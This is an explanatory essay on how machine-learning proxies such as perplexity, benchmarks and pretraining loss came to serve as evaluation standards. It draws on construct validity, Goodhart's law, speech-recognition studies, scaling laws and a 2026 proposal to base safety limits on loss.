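# From training signal to evaluation standard: how machine learning came to trust perplexity, BLEU, reward models and judge models

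## Training signals, evaluation standards and what it takes to validate a number

Machine-learning researchers can rarely measure directly what they want from a system, such as intelligence, a good translation or safe behaviour. They measure a proxy instead, and often rely on a proxy designed for one purpose to serve another. A recent example is perplexity, a score for how badly a language model predicts text. Developers train language models by lowering this score. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should also use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Perplexity is calculated the same way in both uses, but evidence that justifies training on a number does not automatically justify using it to set safety limits.

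### Making a language model, and four uses for a number

Developers make a language model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, they run a network with initially random settings over an enormous amount of text. At each point the network assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, and an algorithm then adjusts the settings to make the actual next token more probable. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains that the algorithm reduces the average surprisal. The surprisal of a token is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, so a token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of one bit and a token with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of three bits. This average is called the pretraining loss, or cross-entropy, and it is the logarithm of perplexity.

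In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model writes complete answers or carries out tasks. Each attempt receives a score, called the reward, and the algorithm makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The reward can come from a mechanical check, such as whether a program passes its tests, or from a reward model, a second network that developers train on human preferences to score outputs in place of people.

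The loss and the reward are both training signals, numbers that the training procedure tries to lower or raise. Training puts more strain on a number than other uses do, because an algorithm may adjust billions of parameters solely to improve it. But a training signal only has to point in a useful direction from the model's current state, so nobody needs to interpret a particular value, such as a loss of 0.9.

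Engineers also use numbers to steer development, comparing two drafts of a system and keeping the one with the better score, perhaps hundreds of times in a project. Researchers publish scores in papers and on leaderboards, where outsiders read them as evidence about which system is better. A company or a regulator may also use a number to decide whether to release or restrict a system. The absolute value then matters a great deal, since a common limit only works if the same score means roughly the same thing at different companies. A number that people accept as grounds for ranking, publishing, releasing or restricting a system is an evaluation standard. Its role changes when people begin to rely on it for a use its makers didn't have in mind.

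In practice the uses overlap. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) point out that benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule) help determine which improvements researchers count as useful. As researchers work to raise scores on a popular benchmark, they gradually accumulate methods that suit that benchmark in particular. So a public benchmark can shape systems even if nobody trains on it.

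### Construct validity

Validating a proxy means gathering evidence that it tracks what it stands for, in the range and for the use in question. Psychologists, who also measure things that nobody can observe, had to work out what counts as such evidence long before computer scientists did.

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, wrote for testers who had no fully trustworthy independent measurement to check a test against. They called an unobservable attribute, such as anxiety or intelligence, a construct. In one invented example, scores on a test X have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 means a perfect one.) That coefficient is enough if the tester only wants to predict sweating. It is not enough to show that X measures proneness to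 anxiety, because X might measure academic ambition instead, and ambitious students would sweat too. To decide between the two explanations, the tester has to check how X relates to other measures. In the example, X also correlates with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with an existing anxiety scale (0.68), but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims, which makes the ambition explanation hard to defend.

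Cronbach and Meehl reached a conclusion that matters for any number put to a new use: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The same score can support one inference and fail to support another, so they asked for new data whenever someone interprets an old test in a new way. Until that evidence is in, they held, a user has no justification for basing final decisions on the test.

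They also described something close to a check on whether a measure remains valid when it is optimised. If coaching raises pupils' scores on a mental test and their schoolwork improves too, the test still counts as a measure of intellectual functioning. If only the scores improve, the test was already a poor measure of it. Anyone who trains a system on a proxy can run the same experiment by raising the proxy score and then checking a separate measure of performance.

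A metric that disagrees with human raters could in principle be the better instrument. People first took the mercury thermometer seriously because it roughly agreed with how hot things felt. They came to trust it over touch after finding that melting points measured with it barely varied and that gas pressure rose almost linearly with its reading. Cronbach and Meehl tell a similar, more debatable story about Binet's intelligence scale, which won acceptance by agreeing with schoolteachers and which testers later preferred to the teachers' judgement. But the thermometer was supported by independent regularities and eventually by a physical theory, and few metrics in machine learning have comparable support.

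*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applied these ideas to computational systems. It separates the construct from its operationalisation, the procedure that produces the number, and divides construct validity into seven aspects. The values should look plausible (face validity), and the procedure should cover the whole construct and nothing else (content validity). The values should agree with established measures of the same thing (convergent validity) without tracking things they should not (discriminant validity). They should also predict related facts that the procedure did not use (predictive validity) and support substantive hypotheses about the construct (hypothesis validity). The seventh aspect, consequential validity, concerns what happens once people act on the values. Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity in each of these senses is always a matter of degree.

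Their example of American health-care software shows why the usual computer-science check, testing a model on data held out of training, is not enough. Some care programmes are meant for the patients with the greatest needs, but many of the models that pick the patients predict costs instead, because costs are on record. Such a model can do very well on held-out data and still pick the wrong people, because patients with poor access to care run up smaller bills for the same illness. In a model that Obermeyer and colleagues analysed, only 18% of the selected patients were Black, and Black and white patients with similar predicted costs were not similarly healthy. A held-out test could not have exposed this, since the held-out records contained costs too.

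Agreement between metrics can mislead in much the same way. COMPAS, a program American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, uses arrests as a stand-in for crimes. Jacobs and Wallach expect its scores to correlate with those of other programs that do the same, but that correlation would be no evidence that arrests are a good stand-in.

### What reviewers found in language-model benchmarks

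Bean and colleagues examined how far benchmark designers meet these demands. From 46,114 papers at six leading conferences, they selected 445 that introduced or substantially modified a benchmark for language models. A group of 29 expert reviewers then answered the same questions about each paper.

Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered evidence that the benchmark measured what its designers intended. The reviewers counted loosely, accepting arguments as well as data, such as an author's suggestion that a design captured users' intentions better. About a third (35.2%) compared their results with another benchmark for a similar ability, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Most papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were of contested ideas such as "harmlessness". Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete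 real-world tasks.

These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently coded a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release outside conferences. However, 16% is so low that the true figure would be acceptable only if the error were large. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) makes the same general complaint about AI evaluation.

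Whether a benchmark is valid depends on what people infer from its scores, as GSM8K, a widely used set of school arithmetic word problems, shows. Bean and colleagues consider it generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school maths, but are less comfortable treating its scores as evidence of general logical reasoning. Models also do markedly worse on newly written questions of the same kind, probably because the original questions were in their training data.

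### Goodhart's law

A proxy can pass all these checks and still fail once people act on it. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. The corresponding failure in machine learning is over-optimisation, in which further optimisation keeps improving the proxy while the thing it stands for stalls or gets worse. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms.

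- Regressional: the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so anyone who picks high scorers also picks lucky ones.
- Extremal: the proxy tracked the goal over the range that people had observed, and optimisation moves the system outside it. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its design allows for, and past that point the old relation between readings and storm damage no longer holds.
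- Causal: someone intervenes in a way that breaks the link. A teacher who alters grades is the crude case. A teacher who coaches test-taking skills in general may raise scores on two different tests while lowering the correlation between them.
- Adversarial: another party with its own aims exploits the metric, as in the (possibly legendary) story of colonial officials in India who paid for dead cobras and got cobra farms.

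The mechanisms correspond loosely to how a number is used. Choosing the best of several finished drafts is pure selection, so the regressional effect is always present. Training changes the system itself, which can move a model into unfamiliar conditions or raise its score without improving quality. Rankings and legal limits involve people who stand to gain from the result.

### Selection and narrow ranges, with numbers

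Take the regressional case first. Suppose that an item's score is its true quality plus independent noise, that both follow a bell curve centred on 0, and that each has a variance (a measure of spread) of 1. The expected quality of an item with score m is then

expected quality = m × var(quality) / (var(quality) + var(noise)) = m × 1 / (1 + 1) = m / 2

An item that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2, so on average half its score is luck. About one item in 430 scores 4 or more, so a developer who screens thousands of candidates will find several and, on average, judge them to be twice as good as they are.

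The developer's choice is still reasonable, because an item at 4 is better on average than an item at 3. Anyone who knows the two variances can also correct the estimate. For this reason, *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats the regressional variant as the easiest to overcome, while the extremal one is harder to anticipate. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* doubts that Goodhart's original remark was about the regressional effect.

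But that reassurance depends on assuming a bell curve. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* considers the same sum of goal and independent error and concludes that the outcome depends on how the errors are distributed. With light tails, huge errors practically never occur, and one can optimise as hard as one likes. With heavy tails, they are rare but not negligible, and an extreme score may be a better sign of an extreme error than of extreme quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the tails of the discrepancy between measure and goal also determine whether the law takes a weak form, in which further optimisation is useless, or a strong form, in which it does harm. Determining which form applies to a metric requires knowledge of its worst errors, and average agreement with human ratings reveals little about those.

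Narrow ranges cause a different problem, which affects the validation study itself. Researchers commonly validate a metric by its system-level correlation, its agreement with human judgement on the ranking of whole systems rather than single outputs. Let the score again be quality plus independent noise, but fix the noise variance at 0.1. The correlation between score and quality is

correlation = √( var(quality) / (var(quality) + var(noise)) )

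This gives √(10 / 10.1), or about 0.995, across a mix of weak and strong systems with a quality variance of 10. Among systems of similar quality, with a variance of 0.1, it gives √(0.1 / 0.2), or about 0.71. The value falls because the systems are more alike, even though the metric is just as precise. If quality and noise both follow bell curves, the chance that the metric puts a random pair of systems in the right order drops from about 97% to 75%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

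A mixed field is easier to assemble, since a researcher with a new metric can test it on whatever systems are available. But developers and regulators mostly need to tell the best few systems apart, so a correlation of 0.995 over the whole field is weak support for their decisions. Even 0.71 may be too high, because the calculation assumes that the noise is the same at the top as everywhere else, and the top systems are often those tuned to score well.

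Four questions apply to any number that has changed role. What did its makers build it for? What new use did people give it? What did they check when they adopted that use, and over what range of systems? Did anyone test it under optimisation, by training or selecting systems for a high score and then comparing them on a measure not used in the optimisation?

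## Perplexity in speech recognition and early language modelling

Engineers at IBM introduced perplexity in the 1970s as a measure of how hard a speech-recognition task was. By the early 1990s researchers were also using it to evaluate language models, and by the 2010s a lower perplexity on a standard text was a publishable result in itself. Speech researchers could test whether perplexity deserved this trust by comparing it with the number of words a recogniser got wrong.

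### Definition and arithmetic

For a text of N words, a language model's cross-entropy H is the average surprisal per word in bits, and perplexity is 2 raised to that power:

H = −(1/N) × [log₂ P(word 1) + log₂ P(word 2 | word 1) + … + log₂ P(word N | all earlier words)]

perplexity = 2^H

If a text has four words and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the surprisals are 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits. The average is 2 bits, so the perplexity is 2², or 4. On average, the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words.

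One bad prediction can raise perplexity considerably. If the third word had a probability of 1/1,024 instead of 1/8, its surprisal would be 10 bits and the perplexity would rise to about 13.5. A probability of zero for any word in the text makes the perplexity infinite. *Formal definition*, a page of the 1997 EAGLES handbook on spoken-language systems, points out that a model therefore has to concentrate probability on the likely words without giving any word in its vocabulary a probability of zero.

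Minimising perplexity on the training text is the same thing as maximum-likelihood training, the standard statistical method of choosing the settings that make the observed data most probable. The likelihood L of a text is the product of its word probabilities, so

log₂ perplexity = −(1/N) × log₂ L

N is fixed for a given text, so the settings with the highest L also have the lowest perplexity. For example, suppose the text is "a a a b" and the model has a single setting p, the probability of "a" at every position. Then L = p³(1 − p), which is largest at p = 3/4, the actual share of "a" in the text. The perplexity is then about 1.75, compared with 2 at p = 1/2.

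Early language models relied on counts of this kind. An n-gram model estimates the probability of a word from the n − 1 words before it, so a trigram model uses two words of context, a bigram model one and a unigram model none. Raw counts give zero probability to any three-word sequence missing from the training text, so IBM's engineers blended trigram, bigram and unigram frequencies. *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English* (Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues, 1992) describes how they chose the blending weights to fit a held-out part of the training data. The quantity that perplexity expresses was therefore already a training signal in such models, whether or not anyone reported it as perplexity.

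### From the difficulty of a task to the quality of a model

A classical speech recogniser searches for the word sequence W that maximises P(A | W) × P(W), where A is the recorded sound. An acoustic model estimates P(A | W), how well the sound fits the words, and a language model estimates P(W), how likely the words are to be said.

Frederick Jelinek ran IBM's speech group from 1972. In his 2009 award lecture, *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, he recalls that the group began with sentences from an artificial grammar called New Raleigh, which strung words together at random along permitted paths. Competing teams, funded by the American defence research agency ARPA, measured the difficulty of their own task by its "branching factor", the average number of words that could come next. Jelinek calls this a false measure. If half the positions in a task allow only one word and the other half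 allow any of 99 words with equal probability, the average number of options is 50, but the perplexity is the square root of 99, or about 10.

In 1977, Jelinek, Mercer, Bahl and Baker presented perplexity as a better measure of difficulty than vocabulary size or branching factor. They gave counterexamples to both older measures and acknowledged that perplexity had weaknesses too. It happened to favour IBM. According to Jelinek, IBM's New Raleigh task had a perplexity of about 7, compared with 2 for the ARPA task, Resource Management. He also notes that perplexity is only an approximate measure, because it does not account for how alike words sound.

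Perplexity described the task in these cases because the engineers knew the grammar's true probabilities. Around 1978 the IBM group moved on to natural sentences from the company's internal correspondence. Nobody knows the true probabilities of English sentences, so the group had to estimate them, and from then on any perplexity depended on the estimate as well as on the text. In work by Lee from 1988, summarised in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Language Modelling*, perplexity on a 997-word corpus also called Resource Management was about 60 with a model that only listed the permitted word pairs and about 20 with a bigram model. The word error rate (substituted, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken) was 6.3% with the first model and 4.2% with the second. The task was the same in both cases, so the difference in perplexity came from the models.

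Brown and colleagues give the mathematical reason why perplexity can grade a model. If P is the true source of the text and M is the model, then

H(P) ≤ H(P, M)

where H(P) is the entropy of the source and H(P, M) is the model's cross-entropy. The difference between the two is a measure of the model's inaccuracy. Nobody knows H(P) for English, but it is the same for every model, so it drops out when researchers compare two models on the same long text.

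This argument justifies ranking models as predictors of text. Brown and colleagues went further, claiming that in speech recognition, translation, spelling correction and other tasks, models with lower cross-entropy "lead directly to better performance", but they offered no test of this.

Researchers still used perplexity to judge how hard a task was after they began using it to compare models and tune their parameters. *Towards an Improved Performance Measure for Language Models*, a 1997 technical report by Ueberla, lists both uses. But perplexity had problems as a measure of difficulty. In a lecture table titled *Performance vs. Perplexity*, newspaper text has a perplexity of 200–250 and a word error rate of 15%, while conversational speech has a lower perplexity, 100–150, but twice the error rate.

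### Testing perplexity against word errors

The evidence for perplexity looks strongest when researchers vary only the length of an n-gram model's context. Language Log's *High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise* (2013) reports an experiment by Chin-Hui Lee and I-Fan Chen on *Wall Street Journal* sentences with a 5,000-word vocabulary. Lee and Chen used the same acoustic model and test recordings throughout and changed only the language model.

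| Language model | Perplexity | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trigram | 58 | 5.1% |
| Bigram | 110 | 7.4% |
| Unigram | 742 | 32.8% |
| None (all words equally likely) | 4,987 | 69.2% |

Perplexity ranks the four conditions perfectly, but they span almost two orders of magnitude, so ranking them is much easier than telling similar models apart.

Four studies between 1997 and 2002 tested the relation between perplexity and recognition errors on more varied collections of models. Iyer, Ostendorf and Meteer (1997) added newspaper and broadcast news text to the training data of n-gram models used to recognise recorded telephone conversations. They reported that perplexity was often a poor guide to improvements in recognition, mainly because it does not reflect which words sound alike or errors in the recogniser's search. Chen, Beeferman and Rosenfeld (1998) built more than thirty varied models.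 Perplexity tracked word errors remarkably well among n-gram models trained on text from the same domain as the speech, but less well when other kinds of model were included. They concluded that neither perplexity nor their alternative measures predicted word errors accurately enough to replace tests with a recogniser.

In *Towards Improved Language Model Evaluation Measures* (1999), Clarkson and Robinson tested 50 language models, including bigrams, trigrams, mixtures of topic-specific models, and cache models, which raise the probability of recently used words. They trained the models on varying amounts of text from broadcast news or the British National Corpus, then measured word errors on six broadcast news shows. The correlation between perplexity and word error rate was 0.955, and it was the same when the models were ranked on each measure.

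That is high, but the same paper contains a counterexample. Clarkson and Robinson trained a mixture model on only 42% of the data so that its perplexity matched the full trigram model's, at 134.4. The word error rate was 37.9% with the trigram model and 39.3% with the mixture model. They then compared how often each model gave the correct word a high, middling or low probability. The two distributions were almost identical, so the difference in error rate had to come from the probabilities of the other words, which perplexity does not measure.

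In an example from Ueberla, a speaker says "bar", and the sound fits "bar" and "are" about equally well.

| | are | bar | cookie | dinner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Model 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Model 1 gives the correct word, "bar", a probability of 0.3, while Model 2 gives it 0.2, so Model 1 has the lower perplexity on this word. But Model 1 gives "are" an even higher probability, so the recogniser will probably get the word wrong. Model 2 leads to the right answer because it puts most of its probability on words that nobody could confuse with "bar".

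This largely explains why the studies disagree. N-gram models trained on matching text probably distribute the probability not given to the correct word in similar ways, so the correct word's probability captures most of the relevant information about them. Mixtures, cache models and models with text from another domain distribute the rest differently. The wide range of quality among Clarkson and Robinson's 50 models also raised their correlation. Even with a correlation of 0.955, two models with the same perplexity could differ by 1.4 percentage points.

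Klakow and Peters (2002) proposed a general formula for the relation:

word error rate = b × perplexity^a

After allowing for measurement uncertainty, they found no evidence to reject it, though this does not confirm it. The trigram and bigram rows of Lee and Chen's table imply an exponent a of about 0.58, which means halving perplexity would remove about a third of the errors. But the exponent is not constant. Klakow and Peters remarked that a falls and b rises as the acoustic conditions get harder, as Robertson, Penn and Dunbar (2024) recount in *Quantifying the Role of Textual Predictability in Automatic Speech Recognition*.

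Published gains vary just as much. Weng, Stolcke and Sankar's *Hub4 Language Modeling Using Domain Interpolation and Data* mixed in text from other sources, which cut perplexity by 20% but word error by only 1.8%. Goodman's *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling* (2001) combined many techniques, which cut perplexity by 38–50% and word error by 8.9%.

In earlier work, Clarkson and Robinson had chosen the weights of a mixture model to minimise perplexity. The resulting model had considerably lower perplexity than the trigram model but made no fewer word errors. Choosing the weights on the correct transcript of the test speech did not help either, which rules out a mismatch between the tuning text and the test as the explanation. In the 1999 paper, they chose the weights with a new measure that also takes account of how widely the model spreads its probability. Word error fell by 0.1 to 0.4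 percentage points compared with the perplexity-tuned weights, a small but statistically significant gain.

### The relation in modern recognisers

*Revisiting the Relation Between Language Model Perplexity and ASR Word Error Rate* (Zeineldeen, Zeyer and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on current systems, in which a single neural network turns sound into text and also picks up some knowledge of language. On recordings of English audiobooks, the exponent was 0.267 for language models with a perplexity below 50 and 0.092 above that. On spontaneous Spanish speech, it was 0.046 below a perplexity of 450 and 0.014 above. Halving perplexity would therefore remove about 17% of the errors in the best case and about 1% in the worst. Zeineldeen and colleagues suggest that the extra language model helps less in Spanish because it adds less new text, about six times as much as the recogniser's own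 transcripts, compared with 80 times for the English recordings.

In another experiment they made several versions of one language model, without retraining it, by making all its predictions more confident or less confident. Perplexity on one English test set ranged from 34.1 to 135.1. After they readjusted the weight of the language model in the recogniser for each version, the word error rate stayed between 3.71% and 3.87%, and the version with the lowest perplexity did not have the fewest errors. A model can therefore have four times the perplexity of another and be almost as useful, if they differ only in confidence and a later step can correct the difference.

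### Why researchers kept perplexity

Researchers knew about these problems. *Acoustic Sensitive Language Model Perplexity for Automatic Speech Recognition*, a Google abstract from 2006, treats perplexity's poor correlation with word errors as common knowledge. Ueberla, who had listed the problems nine years earlier, thought perplexity remained in use mainly because the field had no better measure that was widely accepted.

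Perplexity was also easier to measure and compare than word error rate. Measuring word errors requires a complete recogniser and a full run over the test recordings after every change to the language model, whereas computing perplexity requires only the model and a text. Word error rates also depend on the acoustic model and the search settings, so two laboratories with the same language model would report different error rates but the same perplexity, provided they used the same text and vocabulary.

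Researchers also relied on perplexity because word errors were hard to train on. Chelba and Jelinek write in *Refinement of a Structured Language Model* that all attempts to find an algorithm that sets a model's parameters to minimise word errors had failed. Developers could optimise likelihood, so they trained on that and judged the resulting models by how well they predicted new text. This is a sound reason to train on perplexity but a weaker reason to rank finished models by it, since a laboratory can train on perplexity and still measure word errors with a recogniser before it publishes.

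The choice of perplexity also limited which models people could propose. *Perplexity versus error rate for language modeling* (2014), a post on the blog NLPers, objects that many good prediction methods don't produce probabilities. Such methods have no perplexity, so they could not compete, even if they might have worked well in a recogniser.

### Perplexity as the published result

Brown and colleagues had proposed a competition in 1992. Their trigram model, trained on 583 million words, reached a cross-entropy of 1.75 bits per character on the Brown Corpus, a million-word sample of American prose from 1961. They called their paper a gauntlet thrown down to computational linguists and hoped it would lead to a series of ever lower figures. The calculation involved no recogniser or translation system, and they argued that even a modest research budget would cover it.

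The Penn Treebank, a collection of *Wall Street Journal* text with 930,000 tokens for training and 82,000 for testing, became the common benchmark. Mikolov, Deoras and colleagues (2011), in *Empirical Evaluation and Combination of Advanced Language Modeling Techniques*, note that many researchers had used exactly the same split and 10,000-word vocabulary, which was rare in the field. This let them compare more than a dozen kinds of model in one table. A basic trigram model had a perplexity of 165.2, a good 5-gram model 141.2 and a recurrent neural network 124.7. A combination of many models set a record of 79.4.

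The paper states that its ranking assumes the best predictor of words is the closest to the true model of the language. It partly checks this assumption on a separate speech task, where adding neural networks to a 5-gram model cut perplexity from 212 to 133 and word errors from 12.2% to 10.2%. This is good evidence for that family of models, though it doesn't validate every row of the Penn Treebank table.

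Mikolov and colleagues considered the common practice of reporting percentage reductions in perplexity on different test sets more confusing than helpful. They point out that a 20% reduction in perplexity is a 4.8% reduction in cross-entropy if the starting perplexity is 100, but only 3.6% if it is 500.

Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues (2013) introduced the field's new standard test in *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling*. It was much larger than earlier tests, with about 0.8 billion words of text. Their first goal was the lowest possible test perplexity, whatever the model's size or training time. A standard 5-gram model scored 67.6, the best single neural network 51.3 and a combination of models 43.8, which was 35% below the 5-gram model. They wrote that the benchmark would ideally include data from speech recognisers and translation systems,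 so that researchers could measure performance in applications too, but it did not. Fifteen years after Chen, Beeferman and Rosenfeld's study, they could say only that the fall in perplexity was large enough "to let us hope for significant improvements in various applications".

The benchmark also could not measure how well a model followed a topic from one sentence to the next, because its sentences were in random order. A model's rank was a poor guide to how useful it was in combination with others. A crude method called Stupid Backoff had one of the worst perplexities among the full-sized models, 87.9, but received a weight of 0.20 in the best combination, while the standard 5-gram model received 0.06.

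### Vocabulary and tokenisation

Perplexity is an average per unit of text, so the same predictions give different perplexities when the unit changes. Suppose a model assigns a 100-word passage a total surprisal of 700 bits. That is 7 bits per word, or a perplexity of 128. If the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into units, splits the passage into 140 pieces, the same 700 bits come to 5 bits per piece, or a perplexity of 32. Counted over the passage's 500 characters, they come to 1.4 bits per character, or a perplexity of about 2.6.

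Vocabulary has a similar effect. The Penn Treebank and One Billion Word tests replace every word outside a fixed list with a single "unknown" token. A shorter list replaces more rare, difficult words with this token, which is easy to predict, so perplexity falls. The Penn Treebank list has 10,000 words and the One Billion Word list has 793,471, so a perplexity of 79.4 on the first cannot be compared with 43.8 on the second. Scores on the same test can be compared fairly because everyone uses the same list.

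Brown and colleagues avoided the problem by scoring every printable character, including the spelling of unknown words, so no shared vocabulary was needed. Researchers can make other scores comparable by dividing the total surprisal by the number of characters or words in the original text. They still have to use the same text, apply the same rules for capital letters and punctuation, and keep the test text out of training. Brown and colleagues warned that even subtle knowledge of the test sample, such as which characters appear in it, noticeably lowers the result.

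Perplexity can still depend on scoring conventions after it is converted to a per-word figure. Zeineldeen and colleagues calculated per-word perplexity for two versions of Qwen2, a general-purpose language model, on the same speech transcripts. When they marked the end of a sentence with a line break instead of the model's own end marker, the smaller version's perplexity fell from 355.5 to 167.4, while its word error rate stayed at 4.42%.

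## Pretraining loss as a measure of capability and a proposed safety limit

General-purpose language models have no single test comparable to a speech recogniser's word error rate, because people use the same model to write programs, answer medical questions and prove theorems. But developers have come to rely on pretraining loss, the logarithm of perplexity, for more than training, first to plan training runs and then to judge how capable a model is. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed it as a basis for limits on AI development.

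### Scaling laws as a planning tool

A large training run costs too much to repeat, so developers want to know in advance what it will produce. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI reported that loss falls smoothly as developers increase the size of the model, the amount of training text or the computing power. When text and computing power are plentiful, they found that

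loss = (N₀ / N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters and N₀ is a constant. Ten times as many parameters multiply the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, so a laboratory could train a few small models and extrapolate to a much larger one.

Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind used the same idea to decide how to spend a fixed budget. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), they trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula:

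loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

D is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the estimated loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives a predicted loss of 1.99. A model a quarter of that size trained on 1.4 trillion tokens needs roughly the same computing power, and its predicted loss is 1.94. DeepMind built this smaller model, named it Chinchilla, and found that it beat Gopher on most tasks. On a broad set of exam questions, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than seven percentage points higher than Gopher.

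OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a similar forecast. Before GPT-4 finished training, the company predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. It measured this loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. According to a summary by the software company Weights & Biases, OpenAI used internal code again when it developed GPT-4.5, because training data drawn from much of the internet often includes the questions in public benchmarks.

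These forecasts cover only loss. To draw conclusions about ability from them, a planner has to assume that a model with lower loss will also be better at the tasks people care about.

### How well loss tracks ability

Some of the early support for this assumption came from chatbots. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues at Google (2020) asked people to judge whether each reply made sense and was specific to the conversation. Among versions of their chatbot, Meena, perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in the average of the two ratings. The version with the lowest perplexity scored 72%, compared with 86% for human conversation partners. The team then added a filter for bad replies and adjusted how the program chose its words, which raised the score to 79% and closed half the gap to humans. Neither step changed the model's perplexity, so perplexity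 did not reflect the improvement.

Research on compression provides broader evidence. A program can use a language model's predictions to store a text in about as many bits as the text's total surprisal, so a model with lower loss is also a better compressor. A 2024 comparison of about thirty open models plotted average benchmark scores for knowledge, coding and mathematics against the number of bits each model needed per character of recent text. The points lay close to a straight line in all three areas, with correlations of around −0.95. Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, tested code models on more programming languages and tasks and reported a logarithmic curve instead. They suggested that earlier researchers had seen only one end of the curve. Better compression goes with higher scores in either case, but the shape of the relationship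 affects predictions of how much capability the next drop in loss will bring.

Other researchers have found models for which loss is a poor guide. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) used simplified artificial languages to train models that all had the lowest achievable loss but performed differently on later tasks. They did this by continuing to train after the loss had stopped falling, using a larger model or changing the training algorithm. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of a real model, the billion-parameter OLMo-1B, one pretrained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. After the same training to follow instructions, the version with more pretraining did over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks, apparently because long pretraining had made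 its parameters more sensitive to later changes.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) tested the assumption task by task in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They re-analysed published data and found that performance on a task improved predictably with loss in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the pattern completely. This is compatible with a correlation of −0.95 for averages, because averaging over many tasks hides irregular results on individual ones. Forecasts are also more accurate when little besides scale varies. For models of up to 17 billion parameters trained on two fixed mixtures of data, simple formulas can predict benchmark accuracy from the amount of training compute.

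Differences in training data also make it harder to compare models by loss, because a model's loss on any fixed text depends partly on how closely its training data resemble that text. Patel and Han (2026) therefore used benchmarks in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, accepting noisier results. They combined model designs and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, and estimated that better data had multiplied the efficiency of training by 12.0 and better designs by 3.7.

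Speech researchers had similarly found that perplexity ranked n-gram models well if the models were of one kind and had been trained on similar text. These conditions often hold approximately when a company compares its own successive models, but not when a regulator compares models from several companies or when a company has just changed its training method.

### Pachocki's proposal

Pachocki's argument for giving pretraining loss a wider role starts from the claim that developers' many techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from one process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. On this view, progress in prediction is the best available sign of what is coming. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own measurements, made on a fixed set of internal code that the company keeps out of training, although publishing them gives competitors a clearer picture of its position.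 KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German news article, summarises the values and the abilities that Pachocki associates with them.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Associated abilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | usable step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
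| A newer model | about 0.76 | solutions to open mathematical problems |

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that log-perplexity here is an average of natural logarithms, so the conversion uses the constant e (about 2.718) instead of 2:

GPT-3.5: perplexity = e^0.99 ≈ 2.69

newer model: perplexity = e^0.76 ≈ 2.14

Both values are far below the perplexities of newspaper text in older benchmarks, partly because code is full of brackets, repeated names and fixed phrases that are easy to predict. The drop from 2.69 to 2.14 compounds with every token, so over a typical stretch of 100 tokens, the newer model gives the actual code a probability e^23, or about ten billion, times as high as the older model does.

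Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, the uncertainty of a coin toss. OpenAI's models are not far from that range. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's strongest public model, and 0.732 for an internal model from November.

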